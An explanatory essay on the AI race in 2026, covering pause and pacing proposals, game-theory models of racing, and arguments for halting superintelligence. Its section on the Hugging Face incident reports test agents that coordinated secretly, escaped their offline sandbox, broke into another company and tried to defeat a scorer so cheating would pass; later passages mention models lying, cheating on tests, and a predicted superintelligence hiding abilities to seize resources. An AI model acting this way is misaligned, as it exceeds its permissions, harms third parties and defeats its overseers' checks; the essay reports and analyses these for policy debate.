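# Pausing, racing or attacking: the choices facing governments and companies in an AI race

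## The choices facing governments and AI companies

Governments and companies that fear advanced AI also fear that a rival will build it first. A company that slows down to make its systems safer may fall behind a competitor that takes less care. If it doesn't slow down, it may produce a system that nobody can control. Governments face the same dilemma with rival states, and for them military power is at stake as well as money.

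Prominent figures voiced both fears in the same week of September 2026. On the 6th Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Two days later the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took the opposite view in remarks that appeared in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI.

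### What each side can do

The leading American companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX). Their main Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. All of them work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

A company can delay a model or release it, but it cannot make its rivals do the same. It can publish the model for anyone to download and adapt, as many Chinese developers do, or keep it private while sharing safety findings with other companies. It can also lobby, sometimes against its own public message. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits while its leaders were asking for restraint. OpenAI responded, according to Axios, that it was working on safeguards that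 governments had yet to require.

Governments have more options. They can fund research and data centres, and they can restrict what companies do at home. China already requires AI models to pass safety and content reviews before release, but the rules do not cover later changes, as Hajdari (2026) noted in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*. Abroad, the main restriction is export controls, which are legal limits on selling or renting advanced chips and chipmaking tools to a rival. These controls target the rival's compute, the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. Governments can also negotiate with one another or build alliances that exclude a rival. They can sabotage a rival's project by cyberattack or other covert means, or attack it openly. Military planners take an interest in data centres because they are large and do not move.

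### The basic concepts

The lead, usually given in months, is the time a follower needs to match what the leader can do now. Followers can shorten it by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

The goal of the race depends on who defines it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which leaves out much of what people do. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some strategists expect the first state with superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals lastingly. If they are right, a lead of a few months could decide the race permanently. Otherwise, a country that falls behind is worse off but can recover, and the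 case for running large risks to stay ahead is much weaker.

The expectation can do harm even if it is false. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind. The United States may restrict chip sales to protect itself, and China may see this as preparation for dominance and spend more on its own chips and models.

A pause stops the development of more capable models, for a set time or until conditions are met. Pacing continues development, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes pacing and opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his proposal, companies would take adequate time to align their models, which means making them behave as their developers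 intend, and outside evaluators would confirm it. In a later essay, he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) quoted and disputed that passage in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

The preference for pacing comes partly from fatalism. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin described a widespread belief in the industry that anything that can be invented eventually will be. On that view, an indefinite pause cannot hold, and the most anyone can do is slow development. But pacing is harder to define than a pause. In principle, a company either has or hasn't stopped training larger models, whereas judging whether it has slowed down requires an agreed measure of speed.

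Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how far the company has automated its research, says a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A pause also needs a defined scope, as OpenAI's experience in August 2026 shows. In the week after the company put new security restrictions on one model family, Astra, the computing power allotted to Astra-class training runs fell by 59.2 per cent. Researchers moved to other models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that growth elsewhere made up about 85 per cent of the drop, so the restrictions slowed work on Astra but left the total almost unchanged.

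Any agreement between rivals to pause AI development or control its pace also depends on verification, which is how each party checks that the others comply.

The other pair of terms concerns force. Preventive action uses force now to stop a threat that may arise later, while pre-emptive action uses force against an attack believed to be imminent. Suppose a government learns that a rival is building a data centre that could train a superintelligent system in two years' time. Bombing the building site would be preventive. If the government had good evidence that a finished system was about to disable its power grid, attacking the computers running that system would be pre-emptive. States that claim a right to strike first in self-defence usually rest the claim on imminence, so a preventive attacker has a weaker legal case. It also acts on a forecast, which may be wrong. Most proposals to stop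 an AI project by force are preventive, because they concern systems that do not exist yet. The best known is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

People have argued about slowing AI since at least 2023. The first change in 2026 was in who does the research. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In its full form, a system would design and develop its successor without human help. No company has reported reaching that point, but several have described moving towards it.

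As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Better evidence comes from a controlled test in which Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make a small AI training program run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

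That test has a fixed goal, and people are still better than AI at choosing goals. Anthropic also looked at 127 moments in real research sessions when the human researcher had made a strong choice of what to do next. A Claude model acting as judge rated the AI's suggestion better than the researcher's choice only about 20 per cent of the time.

OpenAI's figures show a similar trend. Before June 2026, its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. In September the company announced that it had an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it aimed to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Running time is a poor guide to results, and more than half of the agents' successes on tasks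 of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. OpenAI also conceded that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

If AI speeds up AI research, it can make both slowing down and carrying on riskier. A small lead may grow by itself, so a developer that slows down could fall further behind. But people also have less time to notice and repair a fault before one generation of models helps to build the next.

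### The Hugging Face incident

The second change was an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The agents were supposed to work alone and without access to the internet. To measure what they could do, OpenAI ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The model mainly responsible for what followed was a research prototype for internal use.

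None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may have had no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave messages for one another and got onto the internet. Between 10 and 13 July, without being asked, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained limited private data and the passwords to some internal systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

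OpenAI did not notice for about a week. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was safe. Its staff discovered only on 20 July that their own agents were the intruders, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). When the company admitted this publicly on 21 July, AI executives pressed it for more details (Fortune, 2026).

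OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR and one from the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to reject answers reached by cheating, and they spent most of their joint effort trying to get round that check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined in even when they recognised in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their task, and some ran experiments that put their own task at risk to gain information for the group. OpenAI's version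 of the test had no such check, so the operation gained them nothing.

These conclusions have limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the earlier episodes in training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. Because there was so much material, they relied heavily on AI tools that METR called "often-unreliable" to read it. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, though METR reported no unexplained removals that were important to its conclusions. The broad account is well supported, since the findings of OpenAI's own inquiry match most of it, but exact counts and explanations of why particular agents acted as they did deserve more caution.

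The incident did little damage. As Amodei noted, nobody was hurt and the economic cost was small. But he worried that a more capable group of agents with the same disregard for instructions could do catastrophic harm, and he thought that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. This is a forecast by the head of a competing company, and METR's findings do not establish it. His other reason for concern, which is easier to check, was that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, so rivals could not blame this one on carelessness at OpenAI. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and expected many other models, including freely downloadable ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Until then, loss of control, meaning AI systems acting against their developers' intentions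 in ways people cannot correct, had been largely confined to theory and laboratory tests. OpenAI regained control in July, but only after its agents had been inside another company's systems.

### July to December 2026

- 10–13 July: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.
- 17 July: President Xi Jinping unveiled a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, with 29 founding members and no major Western democracy among them.
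- 21 July: OpenAI acknowledged that its agents were responsible for the break-in.
- Late July: more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help pace the industry.
- Late July to early August: OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks.
- 26 August: OpenAI and METR published their findings.
- 3 September: OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.
- 8 September: OpenAI revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.
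- 12–13 September: Amodei called for pacing, and within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him.
- 26 September: the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.
- 29 September: President Trump and AI company leaders signed a voluntary accord, the subject of Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).
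- 30 November: Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).
- 1 December: Lifland replied that the better course was to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China.

### Four positions

Supporters of a pause want developers to stop building more capable models until there is good reason to think people can control them. Supporters of keeping the lead want the United States to reach the most powerful AI before China does, because they regard a Chinese victory as the greater danger. A third group wants to use part of the American lead to work on safety, without slowing down so much that a less careful rival could overtake. A fourth group thinks a state should threaten a rival's project with sabotage or military attack,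 and carry out the threat if necessary, before the project creates a dominant power or an AI that nobody controls.

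## Why rivals race when both would prefer not to

Each of the four positions rests on a guess about what a rival would do if its competitor slowed down. Bessent, for example, claims that China won't pause. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show when such a guess is sound and when it helps cause the race it predicts.

### Three models of rivalry

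People who think the race cannot stop usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Each gets a lighter sentence by talking, whatever the other does, so both talk and end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. On this view, a country in an AI race can win by racing if its rival pauses, and must race to avoid losing if its rival races. Neither side can rely on a promise to pause, because each would gain by breaking it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms-control arrangement around superintelligence would be "extremely unstable" because the temptation to break out of it would be too great. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes this claim and disputes it.

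The stag hunt offers more hope of cooperation. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, so neither has a reason to leave as long as he expects the other to stay. But a hunter who waits for the stag while his partner chases rabbits goes hungry. The game has two equilibria, outcomes that neither player can improve on by changing course alone. In one, both hunt the stag, and in the other, both chase rabbits. If the AI race is a stag hunt, two countries would keep an agreement to pause for as long as each believed the other was keeping it.

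The security dilemma explains how that belief can break down. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), traces the idea to the political scientist Robert Jervis and notes that the problem is worst when offensive and defensive capabilities look alike. They often do in AI. The same model can find software flaws for a defender to repair or an attacker to use, and a satellite picture of a data centre doesn't show which purpose it serves.

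Statements of intent can make matters worse. In 2024 Amodei called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He was writing about protecting democracies, but Katzke and Futerman (2024) observe in *The Manhattan Trap* that such language gives China and Russia clear reason to fear for their own security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country that races to be safe may create the competitor it feared. Reassurance can help if the game is a stag hunt, but not if it is a prisoner's dilemma, because then a country would race even if it were certain its rival would pause.

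### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Countries A and B each choose once whether to race or pause, without knowing the other's choice. A receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if B wins safely, and 0 if there is a catastrophe. Here *e* is how bad B's victory is for A. If *e* is 0, A does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a safe victory for B is as bad for A as a catastrophe. B's payoffs mirror A's.

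In this example, the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if both countries race, 15 per cent if only one does and 5 per cent if both pause. A country that races alone wins 95 per cent of the time; otherwise each is equally likely to win. A pause is only a delay, so somebody still wins.

When *e* = 0.5 and both sides pause, they avoid catastrophe 95 per cent of the time. A then gets 1 or 0.5 with equal probability, an average of 0.75, so its expected payoff is 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.713. If A races alone, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to 85 per cent, but A almost always wins, so its average payoff in the safe cases rises to 0.975. Its expected payoff is then 0.85 × 0.975, or about 0.829. A therefore has a higher expected payoff from racing alone, even though doing so triples the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 15 per cent.

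| Payoff to A | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.2 | *e* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.713 | 0.855 | 0.903 |
| A races, B pauses | 0.829 | 0.842 | 0.846 |
| A pauses, B races | 0.446 | 0.689 | 0.769 |
| Both race | 0.600 | 0.720 | 0.760 |

At *e* = 0.5 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B pauses (0.829 against 0.713) or races (0.600 against 0.446), yet both would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. At *e* = 0.2 it is a stag hunt, in which A does better to pause if B pauses and to race if B races. At *e* = 0.1 A does better to pause whatever B does.

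Racing alone and pausing together are equally good when 0.85(1 − 0.05*e*) = 0.95(1 − 0.5*e*), so the first switch happens at *e* ≈ 0.23. The second happens at *e* ≈ 0.12, where A is indifferent between joining B's race and staying out of it.

The risks are identical in all three columns, but the game changes with how much each side fears the other's victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, suggest that this fear might be high because the states are already enemies or because the technology may give its owner a large advantage over anyone else. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. The security dilemma also raises *e*, so it can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma even though the technology has become no more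 dangerous.

Fear of coming second can also override ordinary caution. Investors usually do well to wait when a mistake would be expensive and irreversible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes how this logic fails when a government regards second place as infinitely bad. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might in that case accept a chance of 10% or more of losing control of AI.

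### Racing to the Precipice

The example allows only two choices, but real developers can be more or less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ (mu), and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that harms everyone.

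The payoffs are the same as in the worked example, but *e* is called enmity here. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. When μ is close to zero, skill hardly matters, and every team abandons all precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. The advantage of winning over losing to an equally careful rival is the safety level times the enmity, *e*. The extra danger matters only if the team wins, which among *n* teams happens one time in *n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The expected gain and loss balance when safety equals μ/(*en*). Safety therefore falls as enmity rises, because winning matters more, and as the number of teams grows, because each is less likely to be the one whose carelessness causes the disaster.

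If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful and still have a good chance of winning, while weak teams take more risks to improve their chances. Disaster then comes mainly from races in which every team is weak, because in other races a strong, careful team wins.

If every team has full information, safety depends on the gap between the top two. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5, so each team values a rival's safe win half as much as its own. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 per cent chance of disaster, without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. The runner-up expects 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if it lets the leader win. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, which would leave it no better off. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by overtaking, so the leader accepts that risk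 to stay in front.

With μ at 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity and merging teams. More competitors usually mean more danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because extra teams then make it less likely that a weak one wins. A newer model supports the general rule. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) found that splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

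Unexpectedly, the teams are safest when they have no information, and in most of these cases openness is the least safe condition. That would be awkward for anyone who hopes to slow the race by making it more transparent.

### What rivals know about each other

The result depends partly on the strong assumption that the highest score always wins. In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a higher score only raises the chance of winning, and a quantity they call decisiveness sets by how much. A competitor with a lower score may still win by luck when decisiveness is low, but when it is very high the slightest advantage settles the race, as in the earlier model.

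More decisive races are generally more dangerous, since cutting corners does more to improve a competitor's chance of winning. Openness in such races may show rivals that they are far apart, so they compete less, or that they are close, so they abandon caution. In the simulation that Emery-Xu and colleagues highlight, with enmity at 0.9, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness exceeds about 6. Below that, secrecy, in which each rival knows its own capability but not the others', is more dangerous. Complete ignorance, in which rivals don't know even their own capability, is at least as safe as secrecy at every level of decisiveness, but companies that test their own models every day cannot return to it.

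Nuclear history illustrates the role of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the Americans knew enough to forecast how long the work would take, and they spent heavily and in secret. If AI follows this pattern, the most dangerous stage will come late, when developers know what remains to be done and can see that a rival is close.

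Secrecy can also start a race. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of its long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. Better intelligence in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had four missiles, while the United States had 40. The case shows how badly a state can misjudge a rival, but it is weak support for the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose it as an illustration, and much of the competition was over building more of an existing weapon, which they distinguish from a race to invent one.

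### When catastrophe is worse than defeat

In these models, a rival's victory is at most as bad as a catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman ask what follows if governments take seriously the belief that drives them to race, namely that the first state with superintelligence will dominate all others militarily.

They derive three dangers from it. The first is war. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished, a fear familiar from theories of preventive war. Secrecy wouldn't help, because a rival that could steal the research would keep pace, and one that couldn't would have more reason to attack. The second is loss of control. A system able to defeat every army would be as deadly to its maker as to anyone else if it escaped control, and the rapid progress needed for such dominance would leave little time to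 learn how to control it. The third is that the few people in charge of the system could dominate their own country, even if it were a democracy that had built the system to defend itself.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, and that even imperfect verification could stop it. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, the printed table gives 0 to the racer and 2 to the other side. Restraint would then always be the better choice, which contradicts their text. With those two entries swapped, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. In the worked example at *e* = 0.2, the threshold is 70 per cent. Both games are stag hunts, but restraint in the worked example requires much stronger verification, and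 nobody has measured the real payoffs.

*The Manhattan Trap* also describes a case in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If American leaders consider a Chinese success as bad as extinction, they will build it. Holding back makes sense for them only if it makes China more likely to hold back too.

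Abraham and colleagues reduce the choice between pausing and accelerating to one inequality. Let *A* be the value of reaching AGI first, *B* the value of coming second, *x* the chance that a careful country still wins against one that accelerates, and *c* the shared loss from the added risk. If (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which accelerating is best whatever the rival does. If it is smaller, the game is a stag hunt, in which each country does best by matching the other. With *x* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.10, the game changes from one to the other when *A* − *B* is about 0.22. Pausing is not always best in either game, because one accelerating country is enough to cause all the added harm, so holding back after a rival has accelerated makes nobody safer.

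*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* concludes that the fear of losing never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, if both sides pause, nobody builds superintelligence and the status quo continues. A country tempted to break the agreement therefore compares the status quo with a gamble between victory and catastrophe, and how bad defeat would be doesn't affect its choice. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe is enough to remove the temptation. In the worked example, however, a pause only postpones the contest, so a country that fears defeat has a reason to break the agreement and try to win early. A lasting halt could therefore be easier to keep than a temporary one, provided each side believes it will last. Even then, the more each side fears defeat, the more confident it must be that the other will pause before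 it will do so itself.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which catastrophe can be worse than victory is good, and one country can be ahead. Pausing is perfectly safe in the model, while a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. For evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, the formulas imply that a country will pause if its rival does once catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. It will pause alone only if catastrophe is nearly nine times as bad.

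When one country is ahead, it may pause because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard sees a chance to win and races. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion".

The paper's 15 per cent figure is a judgement based on surveys in which many AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of a very bad outcome. Two of the paper's contributors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Both facts are relevant to the paper's suggestion that a moratorium may be closer to states' self-interest than people assume, though neither affects the algebra.

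### Without a finish line

All but one of these games end when somebody builds the decisive system, and most allow each side only one decision. Real companies can speed up or slow down every month. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, therefore study two firms that adjust their speed continuously in a race with no finish line. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, *g*, which is below the firms' top speed of 1. Once the better AI moves beyond what safety knowledge can handle, a disaster that ends both firms' profits may strike at any moment. If the firms pause, the danger remains until safety knowledge catches up.

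Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the risk is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), evenly matched firms cannot sustain pacing, because they earn more even when both race. If the risk is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and a race between firms that never slow down is not. Between these two limits, either can happen. With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9, both firms would earn more by pacing together, but a leader that slows briefly against a rival determined to race earns 0.3396 on the model's scale, while one that keeps racing earns 0.3448.

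As in the simpler games, rivals race when the risk is low relative to the reward, and when the risk is higher, they can hold back without anyone enforcing restraint. But the simpler games' advice about secrecy no longer applies. In a single-decision race, learning that a rival is close encourages a team to cut corners. When both can respond, the threat of renewed racing deters cheating only if each can see what the other is doing. A firm that hides its internal models can build a lead before its rival reacts, and the longer the delay, the stronger the temptation. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by stationing outside evaluators such as METR inside companies.

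Enmity also has a different effect in the version with a constant risk beyond the safety threshold. Greater enmity (a larger β) means a rival's progress hurts more, which makes a race that both join worth less. This lowers the first limit and leaves the second unchanged, so pacing becomes possible at lower levels of risk.

Timing also matters. If safety has already fallen far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up, so it races on. In a version of the RAND game with many rounds, Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is easier while AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and steady development brings large benefits in the meantime. As AGI approaches, the threat of future retaliation becomes a weaker deterrent. In both models, an early agreement therefore has a better chance than a late one.

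### More than one winner

If the country that comes second can copy the winner cheaply, the gap between *A* and *B* shrinks and there is less reason to race. The second mover might even do better, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge, and then the situation would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

But a side that loses the race can still cause a disaster if it can build its own system. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's effect on overall safety grows. In their model, the world's safety is an average of both sides' precautions, so each side's own caution protects it less, and each takes less care.

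The opposite can happen if each additional project adds a separate danger. In the worked example, the second racer raises the risk of catastrophe from 15 to 20 per cent, so a country with little fear of its rival prefers to stay out. If the second racer added no risk, a country would do better to join a race already under way at any *e* above zero. A smaller prize for coming first weakens the incentive to race, but it does not make the world safer if several careless projects go ahead.

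Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) argue in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, but one that is both close behind and very hostile will take the risk. The leader may be able to persuade a laggard to hold back. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a deal in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology. When the prize is large, the deal works only if the laggard is neither too far behind nor too close.

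Most of the models also have only two players, each treated as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to be harder with more states, and they note that a government facing an election may not act in its country's long-term interest. An American government might want to pause while its companies kept competing with one another.

### When caution costs less speed

Armstrong and colleagues deduct every unit of safety from a team's score, so each added unit of caution slows the team by the same amount. The worked example makes an almost equally strict assumption, that a country that pauses alone loses 95 per cent of the time. If it lost only 70 per cent of the time, with the same risks of catastrophe, the prisoner's dilemma would begin at *e* ≈ 0.45 instead of 0.23, and pausing would be best whatever the rival did up to *e* ≈ 0.26. Anything that helps a careful developer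 keep up therefore partly substitutes for building trust.

Abraham and colleagues mention that haste could also cause minor accidents and a public backlash that stalls development, which would erase the advantage of going faster. Some haste is unrelated to rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates competitive pressure from a developer's ordinary preference for earlier profits, which would remain without a competitor.

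Better safety research won't necessarily help. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, but firms can remain stuck in a race even when safety advances almost as fast as they do. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe add that competitors may respond to a safer technology by taking more risks with it, which can cancel the gain in safety.

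## The case for pausing or halting development

In most models of the race, the winner has a fair chance of a safe victory, which is the reason to race. Supporters of a halt think this chance is small, and some think it is close to zero. If nobody can reliably control a superintelligence, a lead has no value, because the country or company that builds the first one loses along with everyone else.

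### Why nobody would win

The best-known version of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they predict that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* argues that a superintelligence could take resources that people need to survive. Developers create a model by running an automated process that adjusts the numbers inside it until it performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the model makes a given choice. Training a system to finish long, difficult tasks also trains it to get round obstacles, so MIRI expects a sufficiently capable system to develop lasting goals of its own, which developers do not know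 how to choose. Control of more resources would help the system achieve almost any goal, so it would have a reason to take them even if it had no wish to dominate.

Engineers usually solve problems of this kind by trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the book's website, that this method fails when the first serious error kills everyone. The operators at Chernobyl had a safety manual and a reactor that physicists understood, and the reactor still exploded. AI developers have no such manual. A well-meaning democracy would therefore get the same result as a dictatorship, since neither could instill its own values in the system.

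The case for halting development depends heavily on how likely AI is to cause extinction. Suppose a government values sole possession of a safe superintelligence at 1 and extinction at 0, and is sure to win if it races. If the risk of extinction is 5 per cent, racing is worth 0.95, so the government will race unless it values life without superintelligence above 0.95. If the risk is 95 per cent, racing is worth 0.05, and almost any government would rather stop, however much it feared its rival. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless state might accept a 5 per cent risk, but argue that the real danger is far greater and that AI development is "a race to suicide".

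MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively. Most estimates are much lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. Asked about a future in which AI could outperform people at every task, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

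Scher and colleagues think a 10 per cent risk is enough to justify a halt, because governments demand strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. At that level of risk, winning the race could still be valuable, so a government that feared its rival would want assurance that the rival had stopped too. If the risk is as high as MIRI estimates, stopping is the better choice whatever the rival does.

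The evidence for such high odds is indirect. Scher and colleagues point to easier problems that developers have failed to solve. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models sometimes cheat on tests or lie despite their makers' efforts. In the Hugging Face break-in, agents likewise joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their task. These failures show that developers lack reliable control today, but they are weaker evidence that a more capable system would try to seize the world's resources, or that people would have no chance to learn from smaller disasters. MIRI answers that a superintelligence would hide its abilities until it could strike decisively, a prediction that nobody can safely test.

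People can support a halt without accepting that AI is on course to cause extinction. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, said he was sceptical of that claim, but he endorsed the book and thought its proposals for global safeguards deserved serious consideration.

### From a six-month pause to a ban on superintelligence

In an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to halt AI training for six months. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) notes that Silicon Valley did not heed it. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* says the letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, but companies kept releasing stronger models and governments offered no enforceable rules. The last claim overlooks the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, though no government ordered a pause.

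The letter's supporters had no way to make competitors stop. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he is taking part in the race because he believes it would continue without him. By November 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had offered governments a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development, based partly on treaties restricting nuclear and chemical weapons.

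The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with its Statement on Superintelligence, which set conditions instead of a time limit. The signatories want superintelligence prohibited until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump, also signed.

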